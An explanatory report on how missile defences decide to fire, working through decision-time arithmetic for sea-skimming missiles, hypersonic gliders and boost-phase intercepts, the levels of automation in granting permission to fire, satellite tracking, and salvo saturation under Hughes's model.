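# Hypersonic missiles, large salvos and the automation of missile defence

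## How a missile defence decides to fire

A missile defence is a network of sensors, computers, launchers and people that finds an incoming missile or aircraft and tries to destroy it before it arrives. Most defences launch an interceptor, a missile aimed at where the target will be seconds or minutes later. Navies carry such defences on warships, armies set them up around bases and cities, and the United States keeps one against long-range missiles aimed at its own territory. The engagement window is the period in which an interceptor can launch in time to meet the target. The sensors need part of that window to find and track the target, and the time left before the last useful launch is the decision time.

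Newer weapons leave people less time to decide whether to fire. Some fly fast and turn on the way, and others come in a salvo, a group timed to arrive at about the same time. Many military planners conclude that people must therefore let the machine decide more. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, the American homeland missile defence programme that began in 2025, made this case at a symposium in August 2026. According to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*, he wants operators to be able to choose any degree of automation, "from none to fully automated", and expects them to choose more as a fight speeds up.

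That argument combines the claim that the defence must calculate faster with the claim that it must ask a person for permission less often. The first can be true without the second, and seeing where they differ requires following a single engagement step by step.

### One engagement, step by step

*Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) describes how a destroyer equipped with Aegis, the US Navy's main shipboard combat system, responds to a single incoming missile. The ship's fire-control system consists of the sensors, computers and links that track the target, compute the intercept, and launch and guide the interceptor.

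First the radar has to detect something, and people do little at this stage. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes a radar that can search for targets, track more than 100 of them and guide missiles, all at the same time.

One echo is of little use by itself, so the computer combines successive measurements, from the ship's own radar and from other ships, aircraft and satellites, into a track. A track is the system's record of one object, including its position and velocity, what kind of object it is and, where possible, who it belongs to. The software can smooth the measurements heavily, which gives a steady forecast of the target's position far ahead, or lightly, which follows sudden turns but makes the long forecast less reliable. The system needs a long forecast to work out an intercept point, because the interceptor takes time to get there. A target that keeps turning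 makes that forecast unreliable, whatever its speed.

The next step is to classify the object, which may be a missile, an airliner, a friendly aircraft or a piece of debris. Combat systems store rules, which the navy calls doctrine, for what evidence is enough to identify a target in the circumstances of the day. A computer can apply these rules by itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the American forces' joint manual on air defence, notes that Aegis ships and Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system, can both identify targets automatically. It adds that this saves time when many objects are in the air, but can also lead to fire on friendly forces or civilians, or to an enemy being mistaken for a friend.

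Faster computing does not help much when the evidence is ambiguous. In January 2024 an attack drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. It arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*).

During identification, the computer can work out which weapons could stop the target, when each would have to launch and where it would meet the target. It weighs each weapon's likely effect against the stock on board, then schedules launchers and radar time, and repeats this when another target appears. Bath counts this choice of weapon as part of the decision to engage, which makes sense because permission to fire is useless if no weapon can reach the target.

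The next step is permission to fire, which comes from either a person or a rule. Up to this point, operators can drop a track or change an assignment with little consequence, but a launch is hard to take back.

Once permission is given, the computer takes over again. It gives the interceptor a shared clock and set of coordinates while it is still in the launcher, then ignites the motor. During the flight, the ship may send the interceptor new target data or direct steering commands, or leave it to fly without further input. In most cases, a seeker on the interceptor finds the target at the end of the flight and guides the interceptor to it.

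Finally, the sensors check whether the target has been destroyed. This check is most useful when a defence has several layers, with long-range interceptors outermost, then shorter-range ones, then guns and jamming. If an outer layer has a confirmed hit, the inner layers don't need to fire. Firing once, checking, and firing again only after a miss is called shoot-look-shoot. It saves interceptors, but it requires enough time for two shots and a check between them.

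In a modern radar-guided defence, computers already track targets, calculate intercepts, do most of the scheduling and guide the interceptors. No crew could do those calculations by hand in the time available. NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship-systems command, says Aegis compresses the whole sequence from detection to engagement into seconds, with operators selecting the weapon. Navies automated most of this sequence decades ago, so the open questions about further automation are how far to trust computers with classification and whether to let them give permission to fire.

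### Permission belongs to command, calculation to engineering

Engagement authority is the right, under command rules, to order fire on a target. It comes from the chain of command and from law, so better software does not create it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff manual distinguishes it from identification authority and commit authority. Identification authority is the right to label an unknown contact as friendly, hostile or something else. Commit authority is the right to prepare for an engagement, for example by sending a fighter towards a contact or telling a battery to track it. A unit with only commit authority needs further permission to fire. Even when one unit holds both commit and engagement authority, the manual treats the decision to engage as a separate act.

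In a war abroad, engagement authority starts with the joint force commander, who normally delegates it to an area air defence commander. That commander may delegate it further to regional and sector commanders. A senior commander may also keep the authority because, according to the manual, a lower-level command might escalate a conflict by accident. The resulting delay can therefore be deliberate, and a faster computer at the battery would not remove it.

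A defence can also fail to act for reasons other than a lack of speed. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who both support Golden Dome, point to December 2023, when drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but could not determine their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act. This was peacetime and the drones did not attack, so the case is a poor guide to a fight that lasts seconds. But it does show that a defence with working sensors and plenty of time can still lack anyone authorised to fire.

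The US Army plans to automate the work of missile defence operators but leave the weightier decisions to people. In Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025), Major General Frank Lozano, then in charge of the Army's missile and space programmes, describes how his engineers would do this. They would list what each operator does at each terminal, find the data that drives each action, write down how a person gets from the data to a decision, and then code algorithms to do the same. At certain points the software would have to stop and hand the decision back to a person, because it would lack the authority to make it. Lozano's stated aim was to need fewer soldiers. Unlike the shortage of time, that reason for automation would apply even against slow targets.

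A machine can fire without any human input at that moment and still be carrying out a human order. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of Phalanx, a radar-directed Gatling gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 as a last defence against missiles and aircraft. Normally a person controls it directly. When more threats come in than a person can follow, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode, in which it engages them faster than any human could. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the American policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, sees human judgement in both the commander's decision to authorise the gun's use to protect the ship and the operator's choice of when to switch it to automatic mode.

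That is right about accountability, but the operator who switches on the automatic mode approves a situation and has not seen the particular object the gun will fire at a few seconds later. Whether the order is a good one depends on how well the operator can predict what will fly into range while the mode is on. That prediction is fairly safe close to a warship under attack and much less so over a region full of airliners.

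Gopalaswamy and Dant offer Israel's public warning system as a model for orders given ahead of time. A radar detection can set off an alert within seconds, with no person involved, because officials wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. That discipline is worth copying, though the stakes are higher in missile defence, since an interceptor fired in error can bring down an aircraft, while a false alert sends people to a shelter for a while.

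### Four levels of delegation

Missile defences range from systems in which a person approves every shot to systems that fire by themselves, and four categories are enough to sort most of them.

At level 1, approval of each shot, a person must approve every engagement the machine recommends. An officer sees one incoming missile and one proposed interceptor on the screen, presses a button to approve the shot, and does the same for each further missile.

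At level 2, group approval, a person approves fire on a whole raid or class of targets, and the computer assigns the shots. For example, if thirty drones approach from the north, the officer approves fire on all thirty, and the computer chooses the weapons and the order of fire.

At level 3 (firing unless stopped), the machine selects targets and fires while a person watches and can halt it. Phalanx in automatic mode is at this level as long as an operator is at the console and the target is slow enough for them to react.

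At level 4, the machine fires under preset rules, and no person has a usable chance to stop a given shot. Gopalaswamy and Dant expect something like this for space-based interceptors, which would wait in orbit to hit missiles mainly during the boost phase, the first minutes of flight while the rocket motors burn. With hundreds of launches at once, the system would have to match interceptors to missiles within seconds. If a commander first approved the response to that particular attack, the system would be operating at level 2 instead.

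The word "usable" matters because the same gun with the same off switch is at level 3 against a slow aircraft and at level 4 against a missile that crosses its range before anyone can react. A defence can therefore move from level 3 to level 4 because the enemy has bought faster missiles, even if no commander chose the change.

The more familiar phrases are "human in the loop", usually meaning that a person must approve, and "human on the loop", meaning that a person supervises and can intervene. Both are too loose to use alone. The first covers both level 1 and level 2, although approving one shot is very different from approving thirty. The second does not specify whether the supervisor has time to act. Neither phrase makes clear which loop is meant. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual, for example, uses "no man in the loop" to describe automatic identification, after which a person may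 still have to approve the shot. Horowitz would drop the phrases because they do not distinguish the operator at the console from the commander who approved the mission.

Officers who buy these systems have shared the confusion. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, answered that no such requirement existed. The American directive he was discussing distinguished weapons that engage only the targets or target groups an operator has selected from weapons that select targets themselves. That distinction corresponds to the boundary between level 2 and level 3 in this report.

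### What the defence has to stop

The weapons differ in speed, altitude and ability to turn, and these differences determine which steps of the engagement become difficult. The figures below are rough. For comparison, sound travels at about 0.3 kilometres per second.

| Weapon | Speed | Height | Ability to turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | About 1.5 km/s for a short-range missile, about 7 km/s for an intercontinental one | Peaks below 100 km at short range, above 1,000 km at intercontinental range | Little once the motors stop, though some warheads can steer near the end |
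| Hypersonic glide vehicle | More than 1.5 km/s, often far more early in the glide | Mostly between 30 and 80 km | Can turn throughout the glide, losing speed as it does |
| Hypersonic cruise missile | More than 1.5 km/s | About 20 to 30 km | Can turn throughout powered flight, in wide curves |
| Sea-skimming missile | Mostly just under the speed of sound, some two or three times as fast | A few metres above the waves at the end | Can weave sharply in the last seconds |
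| One-way attack drone | Often about 0.05 km/s | From tens of metres to a few kilometres | Can turn freely and change route |

"Hypersonic" means faster than five times the speed of sound, and long-range ballistic missiles have been hypersonic since the 1950s. After its motors stop, a ballistic missile coasts along a path that a computer can forecast, and commanders can often point their sensors and launchers towards the expected direction of attack. A glide vehicle is lifted by a rocket, then glides and manoeuvres in the upper atmosphere. It flies at a comparable speed but can change course until late in its flight. A hypersonic cruise missile, which is powered all the way, poses the same problem at lower altitude. Both weapons complicate tracking more than any other step, because an intercept requires a forecast of the target's path well in advance.

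Sea-skimming missiles are hard to detect because the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar until they are close. Small drones are slow enough to leave time to respond, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that traditional early-warning systems have trouble finding and tracking them, and that they resemble friendly drones. The main difficulty with drones is classifying them correctly, and giving permission to fire faster could lead to more mistakes.

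### A ship, a theatre, a homeland

The decision to fire depends as much on where the defence is based as on what is attacking it. On a ship, the people who decide are often also the target. Under American rules, every unit commander has the right and duty of self-defence, so a ship's captain can fire at an incoming missile without asking permission. Carriers and amphibious ships generally defend only themselves, while Aegis destroyers and cruisers can also cover other ships and large areas.

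A theatre, meaning a region or base abroad, is more crowded, with several kinds of battery, allied forces, friendly aircraft and sometimes civilian air traffic. There are usually more places to protect than interceptors, so commanders rank the places in advance. The manual also leaves commanders to decide whether, during many simultaneous attacks, to accept weaker evidence of identity and a higher risk of hitting friendly aircraft in order to stop every missile.

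The authority to fire the ground-based interceptors that guard the United States against long-range ballistic missiles originates with the President, an arrangement the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as unique to homeland defence. Abroad, commanders can delegate the authority to fire Patriot, Aegis and THAAD, an Army system against ballistic missiles, down to the tactical level. Golden Dome would join these systems into a single defence of the country, and Guetlein wants no gaps between them. Someone will have to decide how much of the delegation allowed abroad should also apply at home.

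## How much time one missile leaves

The argument for more automation starts from the premise that faster missiles leave less time to respond. The Atlantic Council's *A vision for US hypersonic weapons* (2025) counts this among the attacker's advantages. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, points to such short timelines in arguing that machines must run Golden Dome's battle management without human input, according to *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025). A crew's time depends on where they first detect the missile, where they have to stop it, and how quickly it covers the distance in between. Greater speed alone would shorten that time, but the fastest missiles tend to fly high, where radar can detect them from much further away.

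### Working out the decision time

Suppose a missile flies straight towards a ship or a battery. The defence detects it at a distance Rd and has to hit it before it comes closer than Ri. If the missile's speed is vt, the defence has (Rd − Ri)/vt seconds to do this.

The crew cannot use all of that time. An interceptor with an average speed of vi needs Ri/vi seconds to reach the meeting point, so it has to leave that much earlier. Tracking also takes some time, tt. Subtracting both gives the decision time, D:

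D = (Rd − Ri)/vt − Ri/vi − tt

If D is 60 seconds, someone can spend a minute deciding and still launch in time. If D is negative, an interceptor will arrive too late even if the computer fires the moment it has a track. Letting a machine give permission saves only the time a person would have spent deciding.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of defences against North Korean missiles, uses "decision time" in much the same way, to mean any time left after the defence first estimates the missile's trajectory. According to the study, a defence would use this time to check whether the launch is an attack, some other kind of rocket or a deception, to identify the type of missile, and to resolve doubts about whether the defence itself is working properly. A computer would also need time for these checks, so a system with no decision time acts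 without them as well as without a person.

### A ship and a missile just above the waves

For a low-flying missile, the curve of the Earth usually sets the detection range. A straight line from a radar at height h touches the Earth's surface at a distance of about 3.57√h kilometres, with h in metres. The lower atmosphere bends radar beams slightly downwards, which stretches this by about 15 per cent. The target's own height adds to the range in the same way, so the radar horizon is roughly:

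Rd ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

If the radar is 20 metres above the sea and the missile flies at 5 metres, Rd is about 27.6 kilometres. The example also assumes that the ship must stop the missile at least 5 kilometres away, its interceptor averages 1 kilometre per second and tracking takes 5 seconds. These are round, illustrative values and do not describe any particular ship. The table compares a missile flying just below the speed of sound with one flying at about three times the speed of sound.

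| | Missile at 0.27 km/s | Missile at 1 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| From detection until it is 5 km away | 84 s | 23 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 5 s | 5 s |
| Tracking | 5 s | 5 s |
| Decision time for one shot | About 74 s | About 13 s |
| Decision time before the first of two shots | About 64 s | None (3 s short) |

The faster missile flies almost four times as fast as the slower one but leaves less than a fifth as much time to decide, because tracking and the interceptor's flight take 10 seconds in both cases.

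The last row covers shoot-look-shoot, with 3 seconds to check the result of the first shot. The last acceptable intercept is at 5 kilometres, so the second interceptor must launch 5 seconds before it. The first intercept must happen 3 seconds before that launch, or 8 seconds before the second intercept. At that point the slow missile is about 7 kilometres away and the fast one is 13 kilometres away. The first interceptor would need 13 seconds to reach the fast missile, so it would have to launch less than 2 seconds after detection, before the ship has a track.

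A crew that expects an attack could approve a single shot at the fast missile in 13 seconds, but would have little time to question an odd track. They could not save an interceptor by waiting to see whether the first one hit before firing a second. Full automation would not change this, because that sequence takes 3 seconds longer than the ship has, even with no time spent deciding. The ship would have to fire two interceptors at once or rely on guns and jamming for a second chance.

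Earlier detection helps far more than a faster interceptor. Doubling the interceptor's speed would give the crew 2.5 more seconds for a single shot. If the radar stood twice as high, at 40 metres, they would gain almost 8 seconds against the fast missile, enough to fit the two-shot sequence with about 4 seconds to spare. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres would have a horizon of about 235 kilometres and raise the decision time for one shot to more than three and a half minutes. The ship might still be unable to guide an interceptor until its own radar picked up the missile, but by then the captain could have identified the missile and given permission to fire.

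These figures hold only if the radar detects the missile as soon as it comes over the horizon. Reflections from the waves can delay detection, and each further kilometre the missile flies undetected shortens the warning by a second for the fast missile and almost 4 seconds for the slow one.

### A land battery and a glide vehicle

Hypersonic glide vehicles give radar less warning than ballistic missiles do, mainly because they fly lower. Both fly above most of the air that bends radar beams, so the straight-line version of the formula, with 3.57 in place of 4.12, is the more cautious choice. It gives a surface radar a horizon of about 730 kilometres against a glider at an altitude of 40 kilometres, and about 2,300 kilometres against a ballistic warhead at 400 kilometres. At 3 kilometres per second, or ten times the speed of sound, the glider would cover the 730 kilometres in about four minutes.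 A warhead with the same average speed would take almost 13 minutes to cover the 2,300 kilometres.

Few radars can detect a small target out to the horizon. Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, consider gliders with ranges of up to a few thousand kilometres and put the detection range of ground radars at about 400 kilometres or more. Suppose a battery needs 10 seconds for tracking and has to intercept such a glider 30 kilometres away with an interceptor that averages 1.8 kilometres per second. It has about 97 seconds to decide if it detects the glider at 400 kilometres, and nearly three and a half minutes if it detects it at 730 kilometres. This is tight for a headquarters that has to consult another one, but enough for a battery commander who already has the authority to engage.

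These figures assume a straight path, but a glider can bank like an aircraft, so that part of its lift pushes it sideways. Wright and Tracy's equations give a sideways acceleration of a little over 8 metres per second squared for a glider that banks at 45 degrees while travelling at 3 kilometres per second. The sideways distance grows with the square of the time, so the glider can move about 4 kilometres to either side of its original line in 30 seconds and about 40 kilometres in 100 seconds. It could also dive early or glide farther, which lengthens the possible impact area.

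A battery like Patriot protects an area only a few tens of kilometres in radius, so a hundred seconds before impact the defenders may not know whether the glider is heading for their area or the next one. The computer may have an accurate track and still lack a firing solution, meaning a launch time and direction that will bring the interceptor close enough to correct the remaining error itself. As the glider approaches, the area it could reach shrinks and a firing solution appears. A commander can use that wait to decide. But if the decision depends on what the glider will hit, that information comes late, whether a person or a program is deciding.

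Turning also slows a glider and shortens its range. Wright and Tracy calculate that a glider at 4 kilometres per second would need to build up a sideways speed of 1.7 kilometres per second to turn by just 25 degrees. To get the extra lift, it has to drop into denser air, where drag is higher. A glider that weaves a lot therefore arrives later and more slowly, which gives the defenders some more time.

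Wright and Tracy also point out that most existing American interceptors cannot engage a glider while it is gliding, however early they are fired. The ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California and the Navy's SM-3 do not work below about 100 kilometres, because air would heat their infrared sensors. THAAD has the same problem below 40 kilometres, and gliders slower than about 3 kilometres per second fly lower than that. This leaves interceptors such as Patriot's, which can attack the glider in its final dive.

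In dense air, an interceptor has to turn two to three times as hard as its target to hit it reliably, and its turning force grows with the square of its speed. Wright and Tracy conclude that the interceptor must therefore fly roughly as fast as the glider. They estimate that the best Patriot interceptor reaches about 1.8 kilometres per second, which should be enough against gliders that start their dive at up to about 3 kilometres per second. The Navy's SM-2 and SM-6, which fly at about four times the speed of sound, may be too slow. Automating the decision to fire would not help an interceptor hit a glider that is too fast for it.

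### Hitting a missile while its motors burn

A defence has the least time when it tries to destroy long-range missiles in the boost phase. Gopalaswamy and Dant point out that an interceptor in orbit can help only if it is within range during that phase. How far an interceptor can reach in the time left therefore determines how many the defence has to keep in orbit.

In an illustrative case, 135 seconds remain between detecting the missile and the last useful intercept. An interceptor that flies at 4 kilometres per second and launches immediately can reach a missile up to 540 kilometres away. If someone takes 30 seconds to decide whether to launch, that range falls to 420 kilometres. The area each interceptor can cover shrinks with the square of its range, so the defence needs (540/420)², or about 1.65, times as many interceptors to cover the same area without gaps.

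The penalty can be larger, according to the American Physical Society's more detailed estimates. Its physicists modelled two North Korean intercontinental missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, and estimated how many interceptors would have to be in orbit to always have one in range of a single missile.

| | Illustrative case | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) |
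|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest interceptor launch, after the missile's launch | 30 s | 45 s | 65 s |
| Latest useful intercept | 165 s | 165 s | 285 s |
| Interceptors needed with no decision time | – | 1,600 | 400 |
| Interceptors needed with a 30-second decision | 1.65 times as many | 3,600 | 500 |

The illustrative case understates how much a pause harms the defence against the solid-fuelled missile, because it counts time from detection and assumes the interceptor flies at full speed from the start. In the society's model, the defence needs another 15 seconds to work out where the missile is heading, and the interceptor takes time to accelerate. Adding both to the simple calculation raises the factor from 1.65 to about 2, close to the society's 2.25. A 30-second pause harms the defence much more when the whole window is two minutes than when it is almost four.

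A government could in principle gain those 30 seconds by buying more interceptors. For the Hwasong-18 it would need 2,000 more, which would cost about $40 billion to $65 billion at the cost per interceptor that the society uses for its smallest system. The real cost could be far lower, because launches have become much cheaper than those rates assume. But the society's count also leaves out Alaska and the northern cities and assumes that no interceptor fails, so the number needed could be higher. Whether a person takes part therefore depends partly on how large a constellation the government is willing to pay for, which it has to decide years before any attack.

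By the society's figures, even a system that fires almost automatically needs 45 seconds before it can launch an interceptor at a solid-fuelled missile. For about 30 of those seconds, the missile is climbing high enough for satellites to detect it with confidence. Estimating its direction takes the other 15. Better sensors and machine learning might shorten these steps, but the society says nobody has yet worked out by how much.

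*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) tests how much such an improvement would help. It compares release times of 15, 30 and 45 seconds, where release time runs from the missile's launch to the interceptor's and includes the decision to fire. The time left for the interceptor's flight is the time the missile's motors burn minus the release time. Against a hypothetical missile that burns for only 100 seconds, the interceptor would have 85, 70 or 55 seconds. With a 30-second release time, covering a site that has four such missiles would take more than 5,000 interceptors.

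The 15-second case would need a breakthrough in sensors and highly automated command, and Stein and colleagues say it would leave "functionally no decision time". It could also lead the system to attack peaceful space launches or small research rockets, since the infrared signal from a rocket motor does not show what the rocket is for. Stein and colleagues suspect that the Congressional Budget Office used a release time in this range to estimate the system's size. If so, its estimate assumes that people would have almost no time to decide whether to fire.

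Interceptors on ships, drones or land avoid the need for thousands of satellites, but they have to be based near the missile's launch site. Taking 30 seconds to decide whether to fire would cut the radius of the area from which a fast interceptor could reach a Hwasong-15 by about 120 kilometres, and by about 135 kilometres for a Hwasong-18. These figures come from models documented in the American Physical Society's *Technical information regarding the ICBM intercept calculations* (2025), in which interceptors fired from an altitude of 15 kilometres have a speed of 4 or 5 kilometres per second.

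For a Hwasong-18 launched from north-central North Korea towards Boston, the society found no safe place from which even the faster interceptor could arrive in time, even with no time spent on the decision. For a Hwasong-15 heading towards Los Angeles, a defence protecting Alaska as well as the other states would have to hit the missile within 260 seconds. One protecting only the other states could wait until 285 seconds and use some of the extra 25 seconds to decide. The effect of taking 30 seconds to decide therefore depends on the missile's fuel, where it is going and how much of the country the defence covers.

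### Do hypersonic weapons arrive sooner?

So far the comparison has been about how early a defence detects the missile. Hypersonic glide vehicles often do not reach the target any faster, although the more common claim is that hypersonic weapons do.

*Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) simulated a glider based on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle, and compared it with a ballistic warhead of the same weight on the same rocket. The glider's lift-to-drag ratio, which largely determines how far it can glide, came from an analysis of the HTV-2's test flights in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons* (Acton, 2015). Acton had used that analysis to work out how much warning an attack by such a glider would give.

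A hypersonic glider takes a shorter path than a ballistic missile on its usual high arc, but air drag slows it down. A glider that starts its glide at 6 kilometres per second loses half its speed over the next 6,000 kilometres. Over intercontinental distances, it arrives slightly earlier than a warhead on the high arc but later than the same warhead on a depressed trajectory, a flatter ballistic path that is shorter than the high arc and still mostly above the atmosphere.

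How much time a defender loses to a hypersonic missile depends on what the defender faced before. A ballistic missile needs more energy to cover the same range on a flatter path, so an attacker may prefer a high arc. A defender used to planning for high arcs does lose a little time against a hypersonic missile, but an attacker could also save those minutes by firing ballistic missiles on a flatter path.

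The result is similar at shorter ranges, where most new gliders are meant to be used. In their 2023 paper, Wright and Tracy compared gliders with ballistic missiles whose warheads can manoeuvre on the way down. A glider that had slowed to five times the speed of sound by the time it dived took 20 per cent longer than a manoeuvring warhead on a somewhat flattened path over 1,000 kilometres, and about 30 per cent longer over 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres. A glider fast enough to evade Patriot arrived sooner, but beyond 2,000 kilometres it still took longer than the warhead.

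Breaking Defense (2021) asked whether the HTV-2, which last flew in 2011, is a fair stand-in for newer weapons, and noted that the modellers accepted that better designs would change their results. Wright and Tracy addressed this in the online appendix to their 2023 paper. They found that a higher lift-to-drag ratio lets a glider go further or use a smaller rocket, but has little effect on how long it takes to reach a given distance. The glider that the US Army and Navy are developing probably has a lower ratio than the HTV-2. A secret design could perform better than any public model, but it would still be slowed by drag, as all gliders are.

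Hypersonic cruise missiles, unlike gliders, have engines that keep up their speed. Wright and Tracy (2024), in *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, modelled near-term versions on the X-51A, which the United States tested between 2010 and 2013. They found that these missiles can be lighter than gliders, which would let an aircraft carry more of them. Their fuel limits them to about eight to ten times the speed of sound, so they are unlikely to match the speed of the fastest gliders.

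### What satellites give back

Infrared satellites can detect a glider that stays below a radar's horizon. They can detect the rocket that launches it, just as they detect ballistic missiles, and then the glider, because friction and compression heat its surface to well over 1,000 degrees.

Tracy and Wright calculated how long American early-warning satellites could follow a glider that starts its glide at 6 kilometres per second. Satellites of a type that dates from the 1970s could follow it for the first 19 minutes, or about three quarters of its maximum range. Newer satellites, which began to replace them in 2011, could probably follow it almost to the end, until it slowed to about 1.6 kilometres per second. After that it could still turn, but only within an area about the size of Pennsylvania, and ground radars would start to pick it up.

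Slower gliders are cooler, so they are harder to detect. By the same calculation, a glider that starts at 3 kilometres per second would be too dim for the older satellites but bright enough for the newer ones. Tracy and Wright's conclusion that gliders hardly reduce the time to respond therefore holds for a country with good infrared satellites. A country that relies on ground radar would lose most of the warning it gets against ballistic missiles.

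To shoot at a glider, a defence needs precise, repeated measurements of the glider's position in three dimensions, sent to the battery or ship within seconds, as well as warning that it is coming. Satellites in low orbit are better placed to provide these measurements than satellites in higher orbits because they are closer, and two of them can locate a target by viewing it from different angles. With such data, a ship could launch an interceptor before its own radar detects the target and let that radar take over later (launch-on-remote), or complete the engagement on outside data alone (engage-on-remote).

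Better sensors would matter most for the new interceptor the United States wants, which would hit gliders before they dive. Suppose it meets a glider 200 kilometres away and averages 3 kilometres per second. If a radar detects the glider at 400 kilometres, the formula gives a decision time of about minus 10 seconds, so even immediate permission to fire would come too late for an intercept at that distance. If satellites track the glider from 1,500 kilometres, the decision time is almost six minutes.

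The satellites have been slow to arrive. *Missile Defense Agency satellites track first hypersonic launch* (Albon, 2024) reported that the Missile Defense Agency's satellites tracked a hypersonic test flight for the first time in June 2024. The Space Development Agency is building a larger network in low orbit. It planned to start launching its Tranche 1 satellites in September 2024 but postponed the launch several times, according to *Space Development Agency delays next launch amid supply chain woes* (Albon, 2025).

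The agency then set the first launch for September 2025. It planned to deliver 126 satellites for passing data and 28 for missile warning and tracking over the following months (Albon, 2025, *York delivers 21 satellites for Space Development Agency launch*). Deliveries for the warning and tracking system paused, then resumed with a launch from California in July 2026 (Scully, 2026, *SpaceX Rocket Delivers Satellites for Military’s New Missile Warning/Tracking System*). The agency has ordered 36 more satellites for missile warning, tracking and defence (Aviation Week, *SDA Taps L3Harris, Sierra Space For Additional Tracking Layer Sats*). In mid-2026, the United States was still assembling the network that would give its batteries and ships this extra time.

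Wright and Tracy doubt that satellite tracking should be the priority. They argue in the appendix that ground radars already detect shorter-range gliders early enough for today's interceptors, so faster interceptors would help more. They also point to a Missile Defense Agency animation in which radars on ships stationed ahead of an aircraft carrier provide the early track and satellites play no vital role. An animation is weak evidence of how a battle would go, and ships cannot be everywhere. But the arithmetic supports their argument for batteries that intercept at 30 kilometres, where even a radar range of 400 kilometres leaves a minute and a half. The case for satellites is stronger if the new long-range interceptor works.

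### Where time has really shrunk

The loss of time is clearest for ships that face fast sea-skimming missiles. In the example, the time left fell from 74 seconds to 13. Navies have had to plan for supersonic sea-skimmers since the 1980s, before the current interest in hypersonic weapons.

A hypersonic cruise missile may leave a ship more time than an old subsonic one because it flies far above the waves. If the ship detects it at 400 kilometres and it flies at 1.8 kilometres per second, the same formula, with the ship's other values unchanged, gives a decision time of about three and a half minutes. That is nearly three times as long as the crew would have against the slow sea-skimmer, though the hypersonic missile would be much harder to hit.

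Land batteries that depend on their own radar also now have less time, because gliders stay low for so long. They still have a minute or more against a single glider in these examples, and satellites or radars placed further forward can add several minutes.

The recent move to solid fuel has shortened the boost phase. North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds and its solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 for about 170, a difference of two minutes that is unrelated to hypersonic flight. Time was already short because a boost-phase defence has to act before the motors stop, so a government that chooses one has to decide within seconds, or in advance, whether to fire.

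A defence has much more time to respond to the same missile later in its flight. An intercontinental missile from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston, and its warhead would coast through space for 20 to 30 of those minutes. With only one missile to deal with, a president or a delegated commander has time to ask what the sensors have found and consider whether to fire. A large salvo would be harder, because they would have to consider every missile in the same period.

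## How large salvos overload a defence

Saturation is the point at which more targets arrive than a defence can track, decide on or shoot at in the time available. Slow weapons can cause it as well as fast ones. Suppose a hundred drones fly towards a base together at 0.05 kilometres per second. The base detects them at 20 kilometres and has to stop them before they come within 2 kilometres, and its interceptors and tracking time match those of the ship in the earlier example. The crew has almost six minutes to decide. But an officer who takes 10 seconds to approve each shot can approve only 35, so there is no time to approve shots at the other 65 drones.

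If a defence has n people or n pieces of equipment for a task, and each is busy for s seconds per target, it can deal with about n × T/s targets in the T seconds available. Faster missiles reduce T, while a larger salvo leaves T unchanged but exceeds the number of targets the defence can deal with. Adding people or equipment helps a commander who is short of capacity but does little for one who is short of time.

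### Four limits

A defence can run out of tracks, guidance channels, interceptors ready to fire or human approvals. Whichever runs out first limits the size of raid it can handle.

A radar can track only a limited number of objects because it divides its time among them all, including friendly aircraft, debris and decoys. As the number grows, the radar measures each object less often and takes longer to detect a sudden turn.

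A guidance channel is whatever the defence must devote to one interceptor in flight. Many older naval interceptors home on radar energy that the ship bounces off the target, so the ship must hold a beam on the target for the last few seconds of the interceptor's flight. Suppose a ship has three such beams, needs one for 5 seconds per intercept, and launches as soon as it is tracking the missiles. It has time for about 36 intercepts before the slow sea-skimming missiles of the earlier example come within 5 kilometres, but only six against the fast ones. Interceptors with their own radar ease this limit because they need no beam from the ship.

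During a raid, a defence can usually fire only the interceptors already in its launchers. Reloading a land battery takes longer than most raids last, and a warship usually has to go to port to reload.

If a commander lets the system approve shots itself, this removes the shortage of approvals but none of the other shortages. Better scheduling software can help a defence engage more missiles with the same number of tracks and guidance channels, even if a person still approves every shot.

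### Hughes's salvo model

Wayne Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, put saturation into an equation. He worked at the US Naval Postgraduate School and wanted a model simple enough to compare ship designs. Two fleets, A and B, each fire one salvo at the other, and fleet A's loss is:

ΔA = (βB − a₃A) / a₁

Here ΔA is the number of A's ships that the salvo puts out of action. B is the number of attacking ships and β the number of well-aimed missiles each one fires, so βB is the whole salvo. A is the number of defending ships and a₃ the number of missiles each can destroy, so a₃A is the fleet's defensive capacity. Subtracting this capacity from the salvo gives the number of hits, and a₁ is the number of hits that puts one ship out of action. If the defence can destroy more missiles than arrive, the loss is zero. A matching equation gives B's losses.

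If three ships can each destroy six missiles, together they can stop 18. If each ship is disabled by its second hit, a salvo of 16 does no damage and a salvo of 20 disables one ship. A salvo of 24, which is only a fifth larger than 20, disables all three.

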